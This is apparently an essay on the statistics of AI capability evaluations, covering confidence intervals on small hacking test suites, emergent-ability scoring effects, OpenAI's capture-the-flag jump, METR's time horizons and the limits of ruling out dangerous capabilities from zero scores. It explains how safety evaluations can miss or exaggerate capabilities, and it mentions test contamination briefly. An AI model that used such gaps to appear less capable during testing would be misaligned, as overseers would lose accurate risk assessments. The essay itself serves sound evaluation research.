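Checking whether two models' confidence intervals overlap is a stricter test than checking whether the interval for the difference between their scores excludes zero. The Wald interval is 35% to 65% for a score of 20 out of 40, and 59% to 86% for 29 out of 40. These intervals overlap, but the interval for the 22.5-point difference runs from 2 to 43 points, which excludes zero.

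The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true gap that a test of a given size will usually reveal. It is larger than the 22 points needed for significance, because a true gap of exactly 22 points would produce a smaller measured gap half the time. To detect a gap 80% of the time, the true gap has to be a further 0.84 standard errors above that line:

minimum detectable difference = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error of the difference

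For 40 items, this is 31 points. The table shows the formula's results for several suites, assuming one run per item, independent items and scores near 50%.

| Suite | Items | Measured gap needed for significance | True gap detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox Bench | 22 | 30 points | 42 points |
| Cybench | 40 | 22 points | 31 points |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 18 points | 26 points |
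| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 11 points | 16 points |
| SecureBio virology troubleshooting | 322 | 8 points | 11 points |
| ExploitGym | 869 | 5 points | 7 points |

The figures for the smallest suites are slightly too high, because a large gap moves the scores away from 50%, and the error is smaller there than at 50%. Clustering among the items would raise the figure for TroubleshootingBench. When both models answer the same items, comparing them item by item usually lowers the error.

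A small test suite often misses modest improvements. If two models have true rates of 45% and 55%, a 40-item test detects the difference about 14% of the time, and the better model scores lower about 16% of the time. Any gap that reaches significance is at least 22 points, more than double the true gap. Readers who only hear about significant gaps will therefore overestimate the rate of progress.

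Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions, even when both models answer the same questions and their scores don't vary between runs, and suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000. In another example, with 198 shared questions, increasing the runs per question from one to ten lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Repeated runs help more when comparing two models than when measuring a single score, because part of the error from the choice of questions cancels when both models answer the same ones.

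Studies with human participants have the same limits. In July 2025, OpenAI tested whether its ChatGPT agent helped novices with biology quizzes, using groups of 33 to 48 people. OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect of 0.6 standard deviations. On one quiz, the average score was 50.5% with the model and 44.7% without it. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +15 percentage points, so the model may have helped a fair amount or not at all.

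### Rankings from ten runs

The UK AI Security Institute's 32-step network attack gives an even smaller sample. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in two of ten, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Two models with the same true success rate of 25% would get different totals about four times in five, so this result can't show which model is better at the attack.

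The two models rank in the opposite order on the institute's capture-the-flag tasks. The news site The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 narrowly beat Mythos on expert tasks, scoring 71.4%. The suite has 95 tasks at four levels of difficulty. If about 24 of them are expert tasks, a comparison of independent samples would reliably detect only a true gap of more than 35 points.

Mythos was the first model to complete the 32-step attack, succeeding in three of ten runs. Three successes in ten don't differ significantly from none in ten. If two equally good models had ten runs each and three successes between them, all three would belong to the newer one about 11% of the time. The evidence for a real advance comes from the number of earlier models that also failed.

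Looking through many results for the largest change makes it more likely that a developer will find a large gap that arose by chance. If a developer compares two equally capable models on ten suites of 40 items each, the largest of the ten gaps will typically be about 20 percentage points.

### Ten steps, one score

Even without sampling error, a score can rise much faster than the skill it measures. Many hacking tests give credit only for a finished attack, which requires every step in a series to succeed. If the steps are independent and the model succeeds at each with probability p, it completes a task of L steps with probability p^L.

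The next table shows a suite of 20 tasks with ten steps each. The last column gives the expected score for the best of 12 attempts.

| Success per step | Success on the whole task | Average solved out of 20 | Chance of solving none | Best-of-12 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3% | 0.6 | 56% | 29% |
| 80% | 11% | 2.1 | 10% | 74% |
| 90% | 35% | 7.0 | under 1% | 99% |

Each model's success rate on a single step is 10 percentage points higher than the previous model's. With one attempt per task, the first model will probably score zero, the second will solve about two tasks and the third about seven. A reader who sees only those scores would conclude that the first model can't do the tasks and that the ability appeared later. Counting completed steps instead would show steadier progress, with averages of 2.3, 3.6 and 5.9 steps before the first failure.

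Best-of-12 scoring makes the jump appear earlier. It raises the weakest model's score to 29%, makes the next model's improvement look like a 45-point jump, and leaves the third model little room to improve. The position of a jump therefore depends on the number of attempts as well as on the model.

Longer tasks exaggerate progress even more. On a 32-step attack, a model that succeeds at 90% of steps completes the whole attack about 3% of the time and has about a 71% chance of failing all ten runs. Success rates of 20% and 30% on the whole attack correspond to about 95.1% and 96.3% per step, so a difference of about 1.2 percentage points per step would explain the entire gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos.

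Real attacks don't follow the p^L formula exactly. An agent can notice a failed step and try something else, which makes the whole task easier than the formula implies. One step may also be much harder than the rest. If a model finds nine steps trivial and struggles with the tenth, its score rises in line with its skill at the tenth, and the scoring rule doesn't exaggerate the improvement.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

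Researchers studying much weaker models argued over this problem in 2022 and 2023. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict such an ability. This is worrying for safety testing because a model that scores zero on a hacking suite might have a dangerous successor.

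Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the sharp jumps come mainly from the choice of metric. In a passage quoted by The Decoder, they also attributed the jumps to having too few test items to measure weak models accurately and too few large models in the comparison.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on arithmetic by models of the GPT-3 family. The models seemed to acquire the skill suddenly when scored on whether the entire answer was right. When the researchers rescored the same answers by how many tokens were wrong, the improvement became gradual, as in the ten-step example but with tokens in place of steps. With more test problems, they also found that the smaller models' accuracy was low but above zero. In a large public collection of tasks, abilities seemed to emerge suddenly under only a few of the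 many metrics in use. The researchers also made abilities seem to appear suddenly in image models by choosing a harsh enough metric.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, accepted the point about test size but rejected the one about metrics. They objected that a smoother metric doesn't explain why scores rise suddenly on exact match, the measure people care about. This objection is strong for dangerous capabilities, because an attack that gets nine of its ten steps right may do no damage. In that case, a rise in completed attacks is a real increase in danger, and the smoother metric is useful for predicting it.

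Their alternative keeps the strict metric and samples far more answers. The method, called PassUntil, runs a model on one item until it succeeds a set number of times, usually once or twice. It estimates the success rate as

r / K

where r is the number of successes and K the number of attempts. To avoid endless sampling, Hu and colleagues stopped at a limit such as 100,000 attempts. On tasks where the usual methods gave small models a score of zero, they measured success rates of around 0.00001, which rose steadily with model size.

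They also derived the shape of the curve. If the probability of each correct token follows the standard law for how a model's prediction error shrinks with its size N, multiplying the probabilities gives

success rate ≈ exp( −c × N^(−α) )

where c and α are constants for the task. Taking logarithms twice turns this curve into a straight line, so results from small models can predict those of a larger one. Hu and colleagues trained models with between 0.03 and 2.4 billion parameters, and used the smaller ones to predict the largest model's score on a programming test. The prediction was off by 0.05%.

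On some tasks, success rates rose smoothly but faster than the formula predicts, which Hu and colleagues call "accelerated emergence". Better measurement removed the apparent jump from zero on these tasks, but did not make them easy to forecast. Hu and colleagues ruled out one explanation based on multi-step reasoning and suggested that models may contain several competing circuits for the same task.

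PassUntil would be hard to use for most dangerous-capability tests. A hundred thousand attempts are feasible when a small model writes a short answer, but not when an agent works for hours. The method also doesn't suit multiple-choice questions, where guessing hides small improvements. Stopping at the first success inflates the estimated success rate, which averages 4.7% for an item with a true rate of 1%.

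*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites work on whether emergent abilities are just in-context learning, meaning that the model picks up the task from examples in its prompt. If that explains a jump, the tester's choice of prompt can determine whether the jump appears.

Chance in training could also produce jumps. If luck partly determines whether a training run picks up a skill, two models trained in the same way could differ sharply. The gap would be real, and the better model would keep its lead on any number of new items, but the gap would be little help in predicting the next model's abilities. Repeating the training several times would show how much luck matters, though this would be extremely expensive for a frontier model.

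### From 27% to 76% in three months

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) cites a jump in capture-the-flag scores as its main evidence of rapid progress. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model specialised in programming, scored 76% that November.

OpenAI has not published the number of challenges behind these percentages. For GPT-5, it used "over 100" challenges at high-school, collegiate and professional level, but gave no count for each level. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) covers only the professional challenges and gives no count. Both percentages presumably refer to the professional level. The two test descriptions are otherwise almost identical. The model gets a Linux machine with standard hacking tools and 16 attempts per challenge, and the score is pass@12.

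Sampling error is unlikely to explain the 49-point gap, even if the set was small. With 20 challenges per model, the 95% interval for the gap runs from 22 to 76 points. With half as many, the interval would still exclude zero, although the normal approximation is rough at that size. The professional level has at least 20 challenges if it makes up even a fifth of the original set.

GPT-5-Codex, a programming model released between the other two, scored 50%. With 20 challenges, neither the 23-point gain before it nor the 26-point gain after it would be significant on its own, so it would be unclear whether progress was steady or came mostly from one of the two releases.

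Wallace and colleagues describe how OpenAI calculated intervals for its pass@12 scores in a study from the same summer. OpenAI resampled the attempts at each challenge and took the 5th and 95th percentiles. This gives a 90% interval, although the paper labels it 95%. The method also covers only the noise between runs, so it doesn't show how the scores would change with other challenges.

Best-of-12 scoring probably enlarged the jump. If every challenge were equally hard, scores of 27% and 76% would correspond to single-attempt success rates of about 2.6% and 11.2%. For a ten-step attack, that is a rise in the success rate per step from 69% to 80%. These figures are only an illustration because challenges vary in difficulty, but they show that a moderate gain in reliability could produce most of the reported increase. Both models had 12 attempts, so a difference in the number of attempts can't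 explain the rise. Retrying also raises scores slowly. Wallace and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75%.

### What changed besides the model

Changing the test set can raise or lower every model's score. OpenAI rebuilt its capture-the-flag set in July 2025, dropping trivial tasks and adding recent ones, and models scored roughly 30–50% lower on the new version. That change came before both scores, so it doesn't explain the jump between them. OpenAI lists no later rebuild, but it doesn't state that the two models took exactly the same challenges.

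The challenges come from public competitions, and a newer model may have seen more of the published solutions in training. The capture-the-flag sections of the two cards don't address this possibility, so its effect on the scores could range from zero to many points.

OpenAI says a primary cause of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's higher cyber scores is that it can work for longer, thanks to a feature called compaction. A model can only keep a limited amount of text in view, called its context window, and hacking commands often produce long logs that fill it up. With compaction, the model condenses its work and continues in a new window. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was OpenAI's first model trained to do this, and OpenAI let it use up to ten windows per task.

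Irregular's results support this explanation. The lab tested the same model without full use of compaction and found no improvement over GPT-5. Both models solved 17 of 18 easy challenges. On the 23 medium and hard ones, the new model solved 9 and GPT-5 solved 12. The 95% interval for the difference in solve rate on those 23 runs from −42 to +15 points, so even this small test is hard to reconcile with a 49-point improvement under Irregular's conditions.

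A month later, Irregular tested the next model, GPT-5.2-Codex, with compaction switched on and up to 1,000 turns per challenge. OpenAI reports much higher average success rates, even though Irregular left out the easy challenges this time.

| Type of challenge | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, without full compaction | GPT-5.2-Codex, with compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 37% | 79% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 41% | 80% |
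| Avoiding detection | 43% | 49% |

OpenAI could use compaction with both models on a benchmark of 34 flaws in web applications, and it saw only an "incremental improvement" from the first model to the second. If the new model was only slightly better, most of the rise in Irregular's first two rows must have come from the changed setup. Irregular's comparison can't isolate the effect of compaction, because Irregular also set the model to its highest reasoning effort and allowed a large number of turns.

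Other testers saw little benefit from compaction. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had about a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a human expert 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval for that task length of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. GPT-5's figure was 2 hours 15 minutes, so METR considered the gain in line with the existing trend. According to the OpenAI card, METR tried compaction in the time available and found no significant improvement over its usual software. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found slightly better overall performance with compaction but worse performance in some settings.

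Most plausibly, OpenAI had trained a model that could sustain long hacking attempts and had given it the software to do so. Anyone with access to both would get the same benefit, so the 76% is a fair figure for judging risk. The 27% is harder to interpret because OpenAI warned at the time that GPT-5's scores were probably lower bounds, which better supporting software could raise. Part of the 49-point difference may therefore reflect ability that GPT-5 already had but that the August test did not bring out.

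OpenAI's next card contains apparent changes in the other direction. It covers 11 simulated network scenarios, and a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 trials. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed nine scenarios, and the newer GPT-5.2-Codex passed eight, failing two that the older model passed. This could easily be luck. A model that succeeds in 5% of trials passes a scenario 56% of the time, so if two models both had that success rate, one would pass and the other would fail about half the time.

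### Separating a real jump from an apparent one

The easiest check is to publish the number of items and the standard error of the difference. OpenAI could do this for the 27% and 76% scores by adding one number to each card. Readers could then also judge the smaller gains between intermediate models.

Rerunning the old model in the new setup takes more computing time but no new items. OpenAI did this when it rebuilt its challenge set in July 2025, retesting two earlier models to compare them with ChatGPT agent. Without those reruns, the harder set would have made the new model look much worse than its predecessors. For the November jump, the missing tests are GPT-5 with software that lets it continue past a full context window, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max restricted to one window. With results for all four combinations of model and setup, OpenAI could estimate how many of the 49 points came from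 the model and how many from the setup. The two effects might still not be fully separable, because only the newer model was trained to use compaction.

Developers can look for a scoring effect in results they already have. With 16 attempts per challenge, OpenAI can calculate the average single-attempt success rate as well as pass@12. If the average rises gradually from model to model while pass@12 jumps, the rise looks sudden because of the scoring rule. Recording how far each attempt got would show progress among models that still score zero. OpenAI kept such records for its simulated attacks in July 2025, when no model could finish either scenario unaided, but cautioned that some important milestones were too hard to detect automatically.

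Challenges written after the newer model's training data ends can test whether that model has memorised solutions. If its lead over the older model shrinks sharply on the new challenges, much of the original jump probably came from memory. This check needs more items than the original comparison because it compares two gaps, which combines the sampling errors of four scores. With 40 challenges in each set and scores near 50%, the lead would have to shrink by about 44 points for the test to detect the change 80% of the time.

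## Too few hard items at the top of the range

An item that a model always solves, or never solves, gives almost no information about exactly how good the model is. A test suite can have hundreds of items and still measure a strong model badly if only a few of them are near the limit of its ability. METR's time horizon, probably the best-known measure of AI progress, had this problem in 2026 as models began to solve its hardest tasks.

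### The information in an item

Item-response theory, a set of methods from educational testing, gives each test-taker an ability and each item a difficulty. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance of success depends only on the gap between the two:

p = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −(ability − difficulty) ) )

A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty solves it half the time. One attempt at the item provides this much information about the ability:

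information = p(1 − p)

A small rise in ability increases the chance of success, p, by p(1 − p) times the rise, so success depends most strongly on ability when p is near 50%. The variance of a single pass-or-fail result is also p(1 − p). The information from one attempt is the square of the slope, p(1 − p), divided by this variance, which leaves p(1 − p). Information from independent attempts adds up, and the standard error of the estimated ability is 1 divided by the square root of the total.

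An item that the model solves half the time has an information value of 0.25. The value falls to 0.09 at a 90% success rate and 0.02 at 98%, so it takes about 13 items with a 98% success rate to provide as much information as one that the model solves half the time.

Suppose a model takes two suites of 40 items. In the first suite, it has a 50% chance of passing each item. In the second, it has a 98% chance of passing each of 36 items and a 50% chance of passing each of the other four.

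| | All 40 items at the limit | Only four at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 50% | 93% |
| Run noise in the score | 7.9 points | 3.3 points |
| Total information | 10 | 1.7 |
| Standard error of the ability | 0.32 | 0.77 |

The score on the second suite varies less, but the estimate of the model's ability is less than half as precise. For an item that the model appears to solve half the time, the 95% interval for its true chance of success is roughly 35% to 65% with the first suite and 18% to 82% with the second. A small error bar on a score of 93% can therefore be misleading, because the score barely changes when ability changes.

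Real test suites have few items near the limit of a model's ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. When a model attempted the same task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. A version of METR's statistical model predicts only about 60% if the attempts are independent. Human completion time is an imperfect guide to how hard a task is for a model, so many tasks whose length suggests they are near the model's limit are far too easy or far too hard for it.

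### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, which the model usually finishes in much less than two hours. The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR prioritizes testing models when the results will inform assessments of risks from autonomous AI.

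In a research note from March 2026, METR sets out the curve it fits to each model's results:

p = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −β(log h − log t) ) )

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task and h is the model's 50% horizon. This is the Rasch formula with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty, plus a slope β that determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the values of h and β that make the model's successes and failures most probable.

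For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, h is about 12 hours. METR's figures also imply that the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 1 hour 10 minutes, which gives a slope of roughly 0.6. On that curve, the model has a 70% chance of completing a three-hour task and a 37% chance of completing a 30-hour task. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, so METR has no task that it would expect Opus 4.6 to fail nearly every time.

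The tasks fall into about 80 families of between one and 20 similar tasks. METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks. For a family of that size, this amounts to assuming a correlation of 0.2 in the design-effect formula. The weighting has little effect, since dropping it changes the horizons by less than 10%.

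To get a confidence interval, METR resamples its data in three stages. It draws families at random with replacement, then draws tasks from each chosen family, then draws attempts from each chosen task. It recomputes the weights, fits a new curve and records the horizon. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded horizons form the interval. This method accounts for the choice of items, their clustering and the variation between runs, which are the three sources of error covered so far.

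### Twelve hours, or anything from five to 66

METR enlarged its suite in January 2026 because it was running short of hard tasks. According to METR, it added 73 tasks and removed 15, taking the total from 170 to 228, and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The change lowered the upper limit of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model at the time, from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

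The improvement lasted only until the next model. The intervals in this table are METR's 95% intervals:

| Model | Tasks in suite | 50% time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 170 | 2 h 18 min | 1 h 8 min to 4 h 41 min |
| GPT-5 | 228 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 170 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 50 min to 21 h 8 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 228 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
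| Claude Opus 4.6 | 228 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 228 | at least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h |

GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% between the two task suites, although the model had not changed. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the different tasks and to random noise.

The interval for Opus 4.6 is lopsided, with an upper limit 5.5 times the estimate and a lower limit a little under half of it. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains why in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks in the suite with estimated human times of more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved four of them reliably, solved ten some of the time, and never solved the other five.

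Those five failures lower the estimate considerably. If each belonged to a different family, about 12% of METR's resamples would include them no more than twice in total. Those resamples have few failures on long tasks to lower the curve, so the fitted horizon can reach several days. The suite has many successes on shorter tasks, which keep the lower limit from falling far.

METR's Joel Becker said in an interview that adding or removing a single task could move the estimate for Opus 4.6 to something like eight or 20 hours (quoted in Timothy B. Lee, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026).

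About 15% of METR's task suite is available online, where a developer could train on it by accident or on purpose. When METR left those tasks out, most models' time horizons moved by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost the whole drop came from four machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.5 had solved them in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of attempts, while Opus 4.6 solved one in 86% of attempts and the other three every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. All four tasks involve optimising something, which Opus 4.6 is generally good at. METR therefore thinks the high scores are legitimate and treats the 40% drop as an example of how much a few tasks can matter.

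The shape of the curve also matters more when there are few hard tasks. When METR counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, a better result than Opus 4.6 actually achieved, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The logistic curve assigns almost no probability to failure on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the whole curve shallower, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. With enough tasks of 20 to 100 hours, METR could observe where the model's success rate crosses 50%, and mistakes on five-minute tasks would hardly affect the estimate. Other reasonable curves lower recent models' horizons by up to 35%, which still leaves them inside the published intervals.

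Human completion times are also uncertain. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. It calculates that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The lengths of the longest tasks are more likely to be overestimated, because too high an estimate can place a task in that group. METR's rough correction for this would cut the Opus 4.6 horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, though METR can't rule out a correction of zero or as much as 60%.

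Another correction raises models' horizons instead. METR ignores attempts in which a person gave up, even though someone who fails after six hours has shown that the task can take longer than that. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that including failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. Including the uncertainty in human times widens the confidence intervals by only 14%, so it adds less random error than the choice of tasks.

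When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite, which had only five tasks that long. The interval for Mythos Preview lies entirely inside the interval for Opus 4.6, even though Anthropic considered Mythos Preview much stronger.

### What the chart can show about the pace of progress

METR's chart plots each model's horizon against its release date, on a scale where steady doubling forms a straight line. Opus 4.6 landed well above the line, with a horizon twice that of GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier. Many readers took this as evidence that progress was speeding up. Timothy Lee objects that nobody can tell whether the acceleration was real or a statistical artefact, because the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from five to 66 hours. Cotra, who thinks progress has been very fast, agrees that the suite can hardly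 distinguish between models at this level.

In January 2026, before Opus 4.6 appeared, METR acknowledged that its error bars had typically been a factor of two in each direction and were widening as models approached the end of its task suite. METR thinks it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

METR points out that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest, because all models attempt the same tasks. But METR resamples the tasks separately for each model, so the published intervals don't reflect the error the models share. If METR used the same resamples for two models and recorded the ratio of their horizons in each, readers could see directly whether one was ahead. That would help compare Opus 4.6 with Mythos Preview, though probably not much when both models solve most of the hardest tasks.

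METR's main defence is that it designed the chart to measure the long-run trend. Horizons grew from about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about three hours for GPT-5 in 2025, a factor of 5,400, or a little over 12 doublings. If METR had the last horizon wrong by a factor of two, the count would be off by one doubling, and the estimated doubling time would change by about 8%. When measuring change over only two months, the same error could create or hide the entire change.

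The reanalyses mostly support this defence. In ErnestScribbler's variations, the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. But ErnestScribbler couldn't test for one possible bias. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, and the doubling time could be wrong.

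The recent trend is less reliable than the long-run one. When METR changed its tasks in January, the doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, while the figure for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR reused the old estimates for its three earliest models. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties. A drop of a fifth is large for a change of tasks, and it affects forecasts because anyone forecasting next year's models would probably use the recent trend.

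Equal steps on the chart may not represent equal gains. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty for AI models from the results and compared it with the time humans need. Difficulty rises steadily with human time over most of the range but is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. A model that improved a little could therefore jump from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one, whereas going from 30 minutes to five hours took a much larger improvement. Another flat stretch could lie beyond 30 hours, and no one will know until METR has results for enough tasks of that length.

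### Longer tasks and tasks without a checkable answer

On November 20, 2026, METR published a new measurement by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. That is about 40 hours, longer than any task in the old suite. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

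Adding very long tasks to the suite is expensive. Timothy Lee notes that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one human attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. METR has typically collected about four attempts per task, which would bring the cost to $32,000 per task. Few experienced programmers can take a month away from their jobs to attempt one.

Cotra also doubts that very long tasks measure the same thing as short ones. Debugging one fault is a single piece of work, but a project that takes a team several months can usually be split into parts that people do in parallel. A model that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might manage much larger projects by dividing them up, so total human time would be a poor measure of their difficulty. Cotra suspects this would work for a surprising number of software projects, though not all.

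The November suite also has tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

These results help compare current models with humans, but a task that every model fails can't show which model is closest to succeeding. The information formula gives zero when the success rate is 0% or 100%. To track progress before any model succeeds, METR would need easier judgement tasks or partial credit for designs that are nearly useful.

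### Pooling many tests into one index

Another way to avoid running out of hard items is to combine many existing tests, as the research group Epoch AI does in its Epoch Capabilities Index. As Nguyen and Fithian explain, the index also uses item-response theory, but it doesn't convert a model's ability into human hours or any other outside unit. It can therefore include tests that have no human completion times. In effect, the index treats each benchmark as a single item with its own difficulty, and it uses results from easy and hard benchmarks together to place all the models on one scale of ability. When models saturate one benchmark, Epoch can add a harder one without starting again.

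Anthropic scores Claude Mythos 5.1 at 161.98 on its own version of Epoch's index, with an interval of 158.20 to 169.00, from 46 data points. The interval extends almost twice as far above the score as below it, which suggests that even these data points include too few results at the top of the range. The interval is also wide compared with the gaps between leading models. On Epoch's own index, GPT-6 Astra scored 166, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162. If Anthropic's scale is similar, all three scores would fit inside the interval for Mythos 5.1.

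Pooling works better for measuring the pace of progress, because the estimate draws on many models and tests. METR examined Anthropic's index in autumn 2026 and estimated that scores had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). METR's overall estimate is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). The whole range is above 1, which rules out the possibility that progress has not accelerated, a conclusion that the horizon of Opus 4.6 could not support.

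Outsiders can't fully check the conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR is also uncertain about what caused the faster progress, although it thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of it.

Pooling results into a single number hides differences between skills. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks the Epoch index down by subject. Astra leads the overall index and set a record in mathematics with a score of 170, but in software engineering it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167.

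A high score on Epoch's index doesn't guarantee competence at practical work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's staff. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

This loss of detail is serious for dangerous capabilities because each safety threshold concerns one kind of harm. Suppose three of an index's 46 results come from hacking tests, and a new model's hacking ability rises by 15 points while everything else stays the same. If the index behaved like a simple average, it would rise by about one point, too little to stand out from an interval nearly 11 points wide. The rise would be visible only in the hacking tests, and OpenAI has already retired two of its own hacking tests as too easy.

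## What it takes to rule a capability out

To rule a capability out before releasing a model without extra safeguards, a developer has to show that the model's true success rate is below a stated level. Many test suites have too few items to show this at the levels that matter. On a short test, even a score of zero is compatible with a capability that someone could use.

### What a score of zero means

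A model with a true rate of p fails n independent items in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If it fails every item in a suite, the 95% upper bound on its true rate is the value of p at which such a run of failures has a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For 40 items, p is 7.2%. A model that solves about one such task in 14 would still score zero one time in 20. When p is small, the equation simplifies to p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Kaur credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who described it in 1983.

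The bound is one-sided because only rates that are too high matter here. The upper limit of the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval is slightly higher, at 8.8%.

| Items, all failed | Upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 10 (the size of CyScenarioBench) | 26% |
| 22 (Sandbox Bench) | 13% |
| 40 (Cybench) | 7.2% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 156 (TroubleshootingBench) | 1.9% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
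| 869 (ExploitGym) | 0.3% |

Ruling out a true rate of 5% takes 59 failures with no successes, and ruling out 1% takes 299. Seven of the fifteen suites in the table at the start have fewer than 59 items, so no result on them could rule out 5%. If a model solves one item, it has to fail 92 others before the upper bound drops below 5%.

The same formula applies to repeated attempts at one item. *REIN* (2026), a paper on teaching models when to abstain, uses it to decide whether a question is beyond a model's ability. After 16 failures and no successes, the success rate is at most 13.4% with 90% confidence, or 17% with 95% confidence. A model that succeeds on 17% of attempts has an 89% chance of at least one success in 12. So even if all 16 attempts that OpenAI made at a hacking challenge failed, they couldn't rule out that an attacker with 12 attempts would usually succeed.

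### Which scores clear a model

For scores above zero, the cautious rule is to call a model below the threshold only if the upper bound of its confidence interval is below it. On a 40-item test with a 50% threshold, a model with a true solve rate of exactly 50% solves 14 or fewer items 4.0% of the time and 15 or fewer 7.7% of the time. To keep the chance of wrongly clearing such a model under 5%, the developer can accept at most 14 solved items, or 35%.

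Under the opposite rule, a model counts as dangerous only if the lower bound is above the threshold, which requires at least 26 solved items. The table compares both rules with a third that flags any score of 20 or more.

| True rate | Flagged unless the upper bound is below 50% | Flagged at a score of 50% | Flagged only if the lower bound is above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
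| 30% | 19% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 40% | 68% | 13% | under 1% |
| 50% | 96% | 56% | 4% |
| 60% | over 99% | 93% | 32% |
| 70% | over 99% | over 99% | 81% |

The upper-bound rule almost never clears a dangerous model, but it raises a false alarm for about two-thirds of models with a true rate of 40%. The lower-bound rule errs the other way and misses about two-thirds of models with a true rate of 60%. Which error is worse depends on what happens after a model is flagged. False alarms do little harm if a flag leads to some extra testing, as with Anthropic's cautious threshold for Opus 4.5, but they are serious if it keeps a useful model off the market for months.

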